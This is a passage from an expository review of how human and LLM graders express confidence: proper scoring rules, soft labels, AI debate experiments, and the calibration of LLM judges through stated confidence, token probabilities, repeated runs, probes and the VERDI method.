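| A spread over all the grades | 5%, 30%, 45%, 15% and 5% for grades 1 to 5 | Whether each grade is correct as often as its stated probability |

Only the last two can be well or badly calibrated, because only they state how often the grader expects to be right. If a grader's "fairly sure" verdicts are right 60% of the time, we can't call the grader badly calibrated, because "fairly sure" may have meant 60%. A number from 0 to 100 isn't necessarily a probability either. If 0 means "not at all confident", a grader who is guessing between two options might reasonably write 0 or 50.

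A spread takes the most effort to give but contains the most detail. The one in the table has an average of 2.85 and implies a 20% chance that the reply deserves at least a 4. A grader torn equally between 1 and 5 would give a spread with almost the same average, 3.0, but a 50% chance of at least a 4.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Graders may exaggerate their confidence if they think it will impress the evaluator. Scoring the probabilities they state can make this worse or better, depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a grader believes there is a 70% chance that the reference label is "fail". If the score is the probability the grader gave to the correct label, stating a probability *q* for "fail" earns 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) on average. This is highest when *q* is 100%, so the grader does best by claiming to be certain.

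Under a proper scoring rule, the honest probability earns the most. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A grader whose real belief is *b* can expect

$$E(q)=b\log_2 q+(1-b)\log_2(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is proportional to *b*/*q* − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* equals *b*. The quadratic rule, based on the same squared error as the Brier score, also peaks there. These are the expected scores for the grader who believes 70%:

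| Stated probability of "fail" | Probability given to the correct label | Quadratic rule (1 − squared error) | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | **0.79** | **−0.88** |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.73 | −1.35 |
| 100% | **0.70** | 0.70 | −∞ |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the logarithmic rule to score judges who had to choose between two answers. The screen showed judges the score they would get if either answer proved correct, so they could see that they would lose 4.3 points by putting 95% on the wrong one. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and a leaderboard ranked them by average score. A leaderboard is an imperfect incentive, because someone who cares only about first place may do better by gambling.

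The incentive also fails if graders misunderstand the rule. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed judges a quadratic score during training, and many concluded that they should always state the highest possible confidence. The researchers removed the score, asked judges in plain words for well-calibrated probabilities, and had every judge spend one to two hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

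### Overconfidence and hard questions

Psychologists have compared people's stated probabilities with their accuracy for decades, often using general-knowledge questions. A review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1977) describes widespread overconfidence, meaning that people are right less often than their probabilities imply. Overconfidence is usually greatest on hard questions and can turn into underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

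Part of this effect is arithmetic. A grader who can't tell a hard test set from an easy one might state 75% confidence on both. That grader will be 15 points overconfident on a set where they are right 60% of the time, and 15 points underconfident on one where they are right 90% of the time. A grader who was well calibrated on one test set may therefore be badly calibrated on the next.

Badly calibrated graders may still know which of their verdicts are least likely to be right. Suppose two graders are each right on 90% of clear cases and 60% of doubtful ones. The first states 95% confidence on clear cases and 75% on doubtful ones, while the second states 75% and 55%. Both rank their own verdicts correctly, but their numbers are not comparable, because when the first grader states 75% it is right 60% of the time, and when the second does it is right 90% of the time. An evaluator who rechecks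 only verdicts below 70% would miss all of the first grader's doubtful ones. Rechecking the least confident quarter of each grader's verdicts would avoid this.

AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda makes a similar distinction. It raises as open questions whether developers could train AI systems better by giving less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or to raters who are poorly calibrated.

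### Collecting probabilities from every annotator

Votes can hide a doubt that every grader shares. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, give the example of an image that every annotator considers 51% likely to show one thing and 49% likely to show another. They all vote for the first, so it gets 100% of the votes, but the average probability they give it is 51%.

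Collins and colleagues asked 248 people about 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. They mostly chose images on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Each participant:

1. chose the most likely category and gave its probability;
2. could add a second category with its own probability;
3. ticked any categories that the image definitely did not show.

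The researchers spread any remaining probability over the categories the participant had not ruled out. They then trained some image classifiers on these labels, which came from about six people per image, and others on older single-choice labels from about 51 people per image. The two groups of classifiers performed about equally well. With only one annotator per image, classifiers trained on probabilities did clearly better. On deliberately distorted images, for example, their average loss was 12.6, compared with 19.2 for those trained on single choices.

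The method needed far fewer people but about twice as much of their time in total. Participants took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single choice, so six people spent about 192 seconds on each image, while 51 people making single choices spent about 92. Collins and colleagues suggest the method for fields such as medicine, where it is hard to recruit many annotators. It makes less sense if the main constraint is annotators' total time.

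The probabilities may have added little. Collins and colleagues also tested labels that used only the two categories each person found most likely, with equal weight on both. The classifiers' error against the older annotators' votes was 1.300 without the probabilities and 1.281 with all the information, each with a margin of about 0.06. They conclude that the probabilities help, but a difference this small could be due to chance. They estimate that choosing two categories would take six people 77 seconds in total instead of 192. These results support the simpler approach of Guerdan and colleagues, who would ask raters to mark every option they find reasonable.

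### Judges who hear one side or both

Experiments on AI debate provide more direct evidence about graders' confidence. Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a judge with less knowledge decides which is right. Researchers compare this with a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer about half the time. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) describes the aim as human judgement that is better, and calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes.

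Michael and Khan and their colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges could not see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific developments, such as mirror-image molecules, and had each person judge only one session.

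| Debaters and subject | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate | Confidence with one adviser | Confidence with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, stories | 74% | 84% | ECE 0.17 | ECE 0.11 |
| GPT-4, stories | 80% | 78% | ECE 0.17 | ECE 0.16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, stories | 78% | 88% | Higher Brier score | Lower Brier score |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 60.0% | 70.1% | Brier score 0.335 | Brier score 0.231 |
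| Claude Opus 4.5, scientific developments | 48.8% | 57.6% | 24.6 points above accuracy | 10.3 points above accuracy |

Debate was better on both accuracy and confidence in every experiment except the one with GPT-4, which quoted the stories poorly and often repeated itself. But even after a debate, the judges' stated confidence didn't closely match their accuracy. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who stated at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, although judges tended to be underconfident when they stated less than 90%.

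A few confident errors can greatly lower a judge's score on the logarithmic rule. With a single human adviser, those judges were right in 74% of cases but averaged −1.24, including a penalty of about 0.2 for the length of the session. Without the penalty they would have averaged about −1.04, no better than the −1 they would have scored by stating 50% every time. Stating 74% every time would have scored −0.83.

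Khan and colleagues found underconfidence instead. When judges read debates without asking questions, they gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. If overall accuracy was 88%, the remaining verdicts were right about 77% of the time, although the judges had stated only 55% to 70% confidence in them. These judges had practised calibration, and the researchers had kept only 21 of the original 30, based on their explanations and how often they agreed with the other judges.

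The judges in the COVID-19 experiment were overconfident, especially when they stated confidence above 80%. With a single adviser, their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50%. Even with debate, their score was 0.231, worse than the 0.21 they would have got by always stating 70%. However, some judges initially rated their confidence in their own answer at 40 or less, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two options. Part of the measured error may come from people treating the scale as a rating rather than a probability.

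The scale used by Carro and colleagues has the same ambiguity, since it ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". The judges' average confidence after a debate was 68, which could mean a 68% probability of being right, or 84% if 0 meant a pure guess. Their accuracy was 57.6%, so they were overconfident on either reading.

Across the experiments, judges were underconfident where accuracy was highest and overconfident where it was lowest. This fits the hard-easy effect, but the experiments also differed in their scales, training and judges.

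Hearing only one side made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a single adviser raised average confidence from 57 to 73, while accuracy went from 51% to 49%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views who started and finished with a wrong answer became 20 points more confident after hearing a single adviser and 10 points more confident after a debate. A grader who reads only a system's defence of its own answer also hears one side, so the grader's high confidence may be a poor reason to skip a second check.

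All of these judges lacked the debaters' knowledge by design. The two newest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, recruited members of the public, so neither measured how well physicians' confidence tracks their accuracy when they grade an AI system's medical advice.

### Giving confident votes more weight

When several people grade the same answer, an evaluator can weight their votes. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a standard method that weights each annotator's votes by their accuracy. Weighting by stated confidence lets the same person's vote count for more on one answer than on another, but it relies on their self-assessment.

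Suppose two graders pass an answer with 55% confidence each, and a third fails it with 95% confidence. A plain majority passes it, and so does adding up the confidence behind each verdict, which gives 110 to 95. But if the graders are calibrated, make independent errors, and see equal numbers of good and bad answers, the right weight for a vote with confidence *p* is

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives the two passes a weight of 0.2 each and the fail a weight of 2.9, which puts the chance that the answer is bad at about 93%. Failing it is still the better choice if the third grader is right more than 60% of the time when they say they are 95% sure. Below 60%, the weighting lets one overconfident grader outvote two better-informed colleagues.

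Khan and colleagues collected four to eight judgements for each question, and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Much of that gain probably came from combining several judgements, since every method of pooling them improved accuracy. Each judge also read a separately generated debate, so pooling reduced the effect of any one weak argument.

Carro and colleagues' results make it easier to isolate the effect of confidence. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A plain majority vote was right in 45 groups (62.5%), and a vote weighted by confidence was right in 47 (65.3%). A difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting helped.

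Confidence was more useful for choosing which verdicts to trust. In a larger pool of judgements made after debates, overall accuracy was 61.3%, but it was 74% among people who stated a confidence of at least 75 and 75% among those who stated at least 85. The people who stated at least 85 made up only 27.6% of the pool and were still overconfident. Each person judged one debate, so this shows that confidence carried some information even when compared between people.

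Evaluators should ask graders how confident they are before the graders talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues let people discuss a debate in small groups, average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%.

Researchers can also estimate annotators' confidence without asking them. *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence* (2016) used people's clicks as they outlined objects in images to estimate how good each outline was. Weighting the outlines by these estimates reduced the number of outlines needed for a given quality by 75% on average. This takes no extra time from the annotator, but drawing an outline produces many more clicks to analyse than choosing "pass" or "fail".

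### Unsure, borderline or disputed

A grader who states 60% may mean at least three different things.

| What the grader means | Example with the reply about the Moon | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "I am unsure" | The grader doesn't know whether tides explain the matching periods | Looking it up, or asking someone who knows |
| "This case is borderline" | The grader knows the science but not whether a half-right reply should pass | A clearer criterion |
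| "Experts would disagree" | The grader would fail the reply but expects 40 of 100 astronomers to pass it | More graders, and a report of how they split |

Borderline cases and unsure graders don't always go together. A well-informed grader may be certain that a case is borderline, while a beginner may be unsure about an answer that every expert would fail. An evaluator who sees only "60%" might pay for more graders when one sentence in the rubric would have settled the matter.

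A scoring rule doesn't separate the three sources of doubt, because it rewards graders for predicting the reference label in every case. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the correct answer was the one that the question's writer had marked. On an ambiguous question, judges therefore did best by estimating how likely the writer was to have marked each answer. To account for this, the researchers asked the debaters, who had read the story, to rate separately how correct the official answer was. The debaters called it completely arguable in 10% of ratings and leaned against it in another 3%. A judge's low confidence on such a question may be justified by the question itself.

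Instructions can also make it unclear what a stated probability means. Collins and colleagues asked participants for their own probabilities but also told them to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, so 70% may have been one participant's personal belief and another's forecast of the vote.

An evaluator can keep them apart by asking the grader how likely they are to have the facts right, whether the criterion settles the case, and how many of 100 experts would pass the answer. For the reply about the Moon, an astronomer might answer "99%", "no" and "40". These questions add time to every grade, so it may be enough to ask them on a sample of answers, or only when a grader has low confidence in their first verdict.

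## Can an LLM judge say how sure it is?

An evaluator can ask an LLM judge how confident it is, as they would a person. Software can also measure things in a model that nobody can measure in a person, such as how close the judge came to giving a different grade. Evaluators have five main ways to estimate a judge's confidence.

| Source | What the evaluator does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Asks the judge to write a number or a word beside its verdict | Only a prompt |
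| Token probabilities | Reads the probability that the judge assigned to each possible grade | A provider that returns them |
| Repeated runs | Has the judge grade an answer about ten times and counts how often the verdicts agree | About ten times the cost |
| Linear probe | Applies a simple formula to the numbers inside the model | Access to those numbers, and verdicts with known labels |
| Written checks | Compares the judge's individual checks with its final verdict | Itemised reasoning, and verdicts with known labels |

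*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so researchers should report which one they tested.

As with human graders, a badly calibrated confidence is still useful if it is higher on right verdicts than on wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, and 1 when every right verdict has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Taking ten points off every confidence can improve calibration but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

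### Grades from token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. When a judge is about to write a grade from 1 to 5, software can read the probability of each grade, including those the judge doesn't print.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
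| Probability of 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Probability of 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Printed grade | 5 | 5 |
| Mean grade | 3.6 | 4.4 |

With its randomness turned off, the judge prints the most probable grade, which is 5 for both replies. The mean grade separates them, because 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.6 for reply A, and 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.4 for reply B. The standard deviations, 1.7 and 0.7, show that the judge was also much less settled about reply A. G-Eval, a grading method from 2023, uses this mean as its score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, which divides by the total probability of the five grades because other tokens also get some:

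$$\text{mean grade}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} p_s}$$

Real output is often less informative. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports logprobs for one grade of 3 of −0.0032 for "3", −5.753 for "2" and −9.878 for "4", or probabilities of 99.68%, 0.32% and 0.005%. The probability-weighted mean is 2.997, which adds almost nothing to the printed 3. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write its verdicts in JSON, a machine-readable format, and more than 99% of the probabilities were above 0.999.

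Such near-certainty can arise because the judge has already written its reasoning. Suppose a judge passes the reply about the Moon in half of its runs, after praising the description, and fails it in the other half, after criticising the cause. In each run it may put 99% on the verdict that its reasoning supports, although the verdict is a coin toss across runs. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading captions with GPT-4o, expresses the full probability of a grade as an average over the reasons $R_j$ that the judge might write:

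$$p(s)=\sum_j p(s\mid R_j)\,p(R_j)$$

A single run gives only one of the terms $p(s\mid R_j)$. That is a fair approximation when the mean grade hardly depends on the reason, as in the G-VEval experiments, but not for the reply about the Moon.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that, on 490 pairs of answers, the probabilities a judge stated were more accurate than its token probabilities. Answer A was better in 61% of the pairs where token probabilities gave it an average 98% chance of being better, and in 76% of the pairs where the judge stated an average of 88%. Averaged equally across five probability bins, the error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. The stated probabilities were still unreliable, since answer A won only 46% of the pairs where the judge gave it an average of 69%.

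### Overconfidence in early and recent judges

In 2023 and 2024, most advice favoured token probabilities. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) developed G-Eval partly because printed grades clustered on a few whole numbers, which weakened their rank correlation with human ratings. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked models how confident they were in their own answers. Most stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and the average ECE of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna was above 0.377. However, Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) had argued that stated confidence could be better than token probabilities for question answering.

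*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. For each pair, the judge had to choose between a correct answer and a subtly incorrect one. The table shows six of the results for stated confidence. Its last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest average confidence the judge can have stated.

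| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 89.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2% | 94.5% |

If a judge is overconfident at every level, the last column equals its average confidence. If that was roughly true of these judges, 13 of the 14 stated an average confidence of 82% to 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%. The better judges were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often, not because they stated lower confidence.

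Using token probabilities or repeated runs instead of stated confidence did not fix the judges' poor calibration. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 39% for stated confidence, 45% for token probabilities and 47% for agreement between ten runs. Mistral-Nemo's ECE was slightly lower with the alternatives than with stated confidence, but it was still 65% for token probabilities and 69% for agreement. Some of this error may come from the scoring. Random choices between two answers would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 20% suggests that ties, or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, counted as errors. A judge stating its confidence in one verdict might reasonably not allow for that.

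### A warning and an argument for each side

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that the old advice no longer suits current models. In the main experiment, ten judges decided whether source documents supported 2,700 claims from AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking tasks. The baseline prompt asked for "True" or "False" and a confidence from 0 to 100, and described what each range meant. For example, 45–54 meant that either answer was defensible. Hsiao's full prompt added two things:

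- A warning told the judge that it had "been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and should look for reasons it might be wrong.
- A debate with itself required the judge to argue for "True", then for "False", and then to decide, all in one response.

The table shows the ECE before and after these additions, calculated with equal numbers of verdicts in each bin. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in balanced accuracy.

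| Judge | Group | ECE before | ECE after | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Older | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| o1 | Older | 11.0% | 5.8% | −1.4* |
| GPT-4.1 | Older | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Older | 8.4% | 5.9% | −1.2* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Older | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7* |
| GPT-5.2 | Newer | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Newer | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
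| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Newer | 10.2% | 8.1% | +1.2* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Newer | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

Calibration improved for all ten judges. Four of the five older judges had a statistically significant drop in accuracy, and none of the newer ones did. Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025", but GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. The newer judges were not better calibrated than the older ones. Their average ECE fell from 11.0% to 7.9%, while the older group's fell from 11.3% to 6.7%.

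Hsiao also tested each addition separately. The figures are average changes from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Addition | ECE, older | ECE, newer | Balanced accuracy, older | Balanced accuracy, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | −4.5 | −3.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Arguing both sides | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.8 | +0.3 |
| Both | −4.5 | −3.1 | −1.8 | +0.7 |

The whole improvement in calibration comes from the warning. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding a debate that argued both sides raised the ECE by about two points compared with the warning alone. The debate's benefits were a wider range of stated probabilities, mainly in the older judges, and slightly higher accuracy in the newer ones. An evaluator who cares mainly about calibration could therefore leave out the debate and avoid generating the extra text.

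The claim that stated confidence now beats token probabilities rests on a narrower sample, which is small for a general rule. Hsiao could compare the two methods only on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which graded news summaries for consistency, coherence and relevance. Experts agreed well about consistency and much less about relevance. With the GPT-4 models, expert disagreement affected the correlation with expert ratings less for G-Eval, which uses token probabilities, than for stated confidence. With the GPT-5 models, it affected stated confidence less. A judge's correlation could also vary less between criteria because the judge did worse on those the experts agreed about, but the average correlation for stated confidence rose steadily across the four models, while G-Eval's fluctuated.

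Token probabilities may be unavailable, whatever the evidence for using them. Claude models have never returned them, and Google stopped providing them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. According to Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 provided them in March 2026 only with its reasoning switched off. Five tokens may not cover even a five-point scale, because some may not be numerals. In the ChatGPT example, the five most probable tokens included a blank space and the word "three".

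### Does the warning add knowledge?

A judge's calibration can improve even if its stated confidence doesn't indicate which verdicts are wrong. If an overconfident judge states the same confidence on every verdict, lowering that number to its overall accuracy brings its expected calibration error (ECE) to zero.

Hsiao's warning states that the judge has a record of overconfidence, which is worst when it answers "False". This information did not come from the judge itself, and all ten judges got the same text, whatever their record. The warning was broadly true of these judges, but it could make a cautious judge underconfident. An evaluator with labelled verdicts could lower the stated confidence with a formula instead of a prompt.

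Some evidence suggests that the full prompt did more than lower the numbers. Moving every probability towards 50% by the same formula keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't change a rank correlation. But with Hsiao's prompt, the judges' rank correlations with human ratings depended less on how much people agreed, both on the news summaries and on 800 items from HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated AI responses. The prompt must therefore have changed the order of some answers. The new order isn't necessarily better, and the effect on HelpSteer2 was small, with the slope falling from 0.280 to 0.258.

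The accuracy figures suggest that the full prompt gave the newer judges little new knowledge. With that prompt, applying the best possible cut-off to their stated probabilities was hardly more accurate than using their verdicts, and those verdicts were only 0.7 points more accurate than with the baseline prompt. A better test would lower the baseline confidences by formula until their average matched that of the confidences given after the warning, and then compare the AUROC of the two sets. Hsiao's six measures don't include AUROC, so for now the warning is best understood as a correction that the evaluator supplies in words.

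### The scale for stating confidence

The numbers a model can choose from also affect its stated confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual confidence scale from 0 to 100, the three values each model used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

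Dai and Wang then changed the confidence scale, but always told the model that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant certainty. They measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it does the task. A value of 1 means the confidence reflects all the available information, and 0 means it reflects none.

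| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model. It also lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. On the 0–100 scale, the models rarely used anything but multiples of five. There are 21 of those, the same as the number of points on the 0–20 scale, so greater detail can't explain the improvement. In the two models that Dai and Wang examined more closely, the preference for round numbers weakened but remained. Multiples of five received about two thirds of the probability on the 0–20 scale, down from more than 90% on 0–100.

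Models adapted poorly to unusual ranges. When the scale started at 60, they kept giving numbers near the top, and on the 3–38 scale up to 21% of Qwen3-30B's responses were clearly out of range. Part of the measured loss comes from converting each response to a position on its scale. Dai and Wang counted a response as highly confident if it was above 90% (in a second analysis, 95%) of the way up the scale. A 95 passes the 90% threshold on a 0–100 scale but not on a 60–100 scale, where it is 87.5% of the way up. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 qualifies, which may also make short scales look worse.

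These models were rating their own answers, so the 0–20 scale may not be best for judges. But it is an easy alternative to test, and counting the different values a judge uses will show whether its confidence ratings are at all fine-grained.

### What a stated confidence draws on

A model's stated confidence could simply be its token probabilities put into words. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly by having Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. They looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

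In the most telling experiment, the researchers took activations from the line break just after a low-confidence answer, before the request for a confidence, and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activations between two equally confident cases did not have this effect. In another test, the researchers blocked the model's access to the question and answer while it stated its confidence, and this made little difference. Gemma had apparently formed a confidence as it finished answering and retrieved it later. The researchers found similar signs in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model.

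Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%, so the stated confidence did more than repeat the token probabilities. But in the same experiments it was slightly worse at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability. Hsiao cites this work as a reason to expect more from stated confidence, though the additional information in it may not be about correctness.

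### Confidence in answering and in judging

Frontier models can be well calibrated about their own answers. In the Confidence Bench test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), compared with 0.1875 for random guessing at 25% confidence. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newest. Higher accuracy did not always mean better calibration, since Claude Opus 4.6 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score but was right only 76.0% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Gemini.

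Five of these models were also judges in Hsiao's experiment. The table compares their ECE on the two tasks. The judging figures come from Hsiao's baseline prompt.

| Model | Answering questions | Judging claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.086 | 0.131 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.169 | 0.084 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.198 | 0.177 |

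The binning differs, so the models' ranking is more informative than the numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best calibrated of the five models when answering but the second worst when judging. Claude Sonnet 4 was the second worst when answering but the best when judging.

The tasks differ in ways that could cause this. A quarter of the Confidence Bench questions are unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day, and a model does well on them by recognising that it can only guess. A judge rarely gets such a clear sign that it is guessing, because it always has an answer to grade, and a wrong answer may be fluent and plausible. Every Confidence Bench question also has one verified answer, while a judge may know all the facts and still be unsure how the experts applied the criterion. A model's calibration as a judge therefore needs its own test, preferably on the kind of answers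 it will grade.

### Repeated runs and linear probes

Agreement between repeated runs shows how stable a verdict is, not whether it is right. A judge that consistently mistakes the Moon's matching periods for a coincidence will pass the reply ten times out of ten. Radharapu and colleagues found that, with ten runs per pair, Llama judges were overconfident and Qwen judges were underconfident.

They also tried a linear probe. They recorded the activations in a middle layer of the judge at the last token of its response, and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict whether the verdict was right. Fitting the weights took 4,000 verdicts with known labels, but the probe then needed only one run of the judge per verdict. The table shows the ECE of two of the judges on new pairs from the same source as the training data, and on two other benchmarks.

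| Judge and test | Stated confidence | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, correctness | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, correctness | 0.108 | 0.145 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was best on the hard tests and worst on RewardBench, where the judges were right about 90% of the time or more. Because it had been trained on harder questions, its confidence estimates were too low on easy ones.

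Much of the probe's gain seems to come from lower confidence numbers, as with Hsiao's warning. On JudgeBench, the AUROC for Llama 70B was 0.580 with stated confidence and 0.581 with the probe. For Qwen 32B, the figures were 0.692 and 0.712, and for GPT-OSS-20B the probe was slightly worse. The comparison also favours the probe because it was the only method that learned from labelled verdicts. Correcting the stated confidences with the same 4,000 labels might have produced much of the improvement, and would also work on closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see.

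### Checks that contradict the verdict

VERDI, the method developed by Qi and colleagues, looks for signs of doubt in what the judge writes. The judge lists the claims in a text, checks each one against a source, and combines the results into a verdict. Software then measures three things:

- the share of checks that point the same way as the verdict;
- how one-sided the checks are;
- how much of the material that the judge quotes really appears in the source.

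It also counts features such as length, negations and hedging words like "however". A small regression, fitted to verdicts with known labels, turns all of these into a confidence score.

In a worked example, a model makes three claims about a job candidate. The judge confirms five years of Python experience and a certificate, but finds no evidence that the candidate led a team of 12. One unsupported claim fails the text, so the judge answers "no". By the definition, only one of the three checks agrees with that verdict, although Qi and colleagues give the share as two thirds. Either way, the mixed checks count as a reason for doubt in VERDI, even though the judge has followed the rubric exactly. The measure makes more sense for rubrics where the verdict depends on the balance of the evidence.

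The table gives the AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini on three public benchmarks and two tasks from the job site Indeed, where the researchers work.

| Task | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries against news articles | 0.371 | – | 0.717 |
| Claims against Wikipedia | 0.523 | – | 0.737 |
| Claims against scientific abstracts | 0.511 | – | 0.910 |
| Claims about job seekers | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
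| Exaggerated promises | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

VERDI worked best when the judge could check facts against a document, but it was no better than chance at spotting the judge's errors about exaggeration. On three of the company's factual tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, sending 18% to 23% of verdicts to a person would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

Much of the performance came from the simple features. On the company's data, they reached an AUROC of 0.843 by themselves, compared with 0.715 for the three structural measures and 0.832 for everything together. The structural measures contributed more on the Wikipedia claims. Even there, at least 80% of the checks agreed with the verdict in 59% of the judge's errors, because a judge that consistently misreads the evidence doesn't contradict itself.

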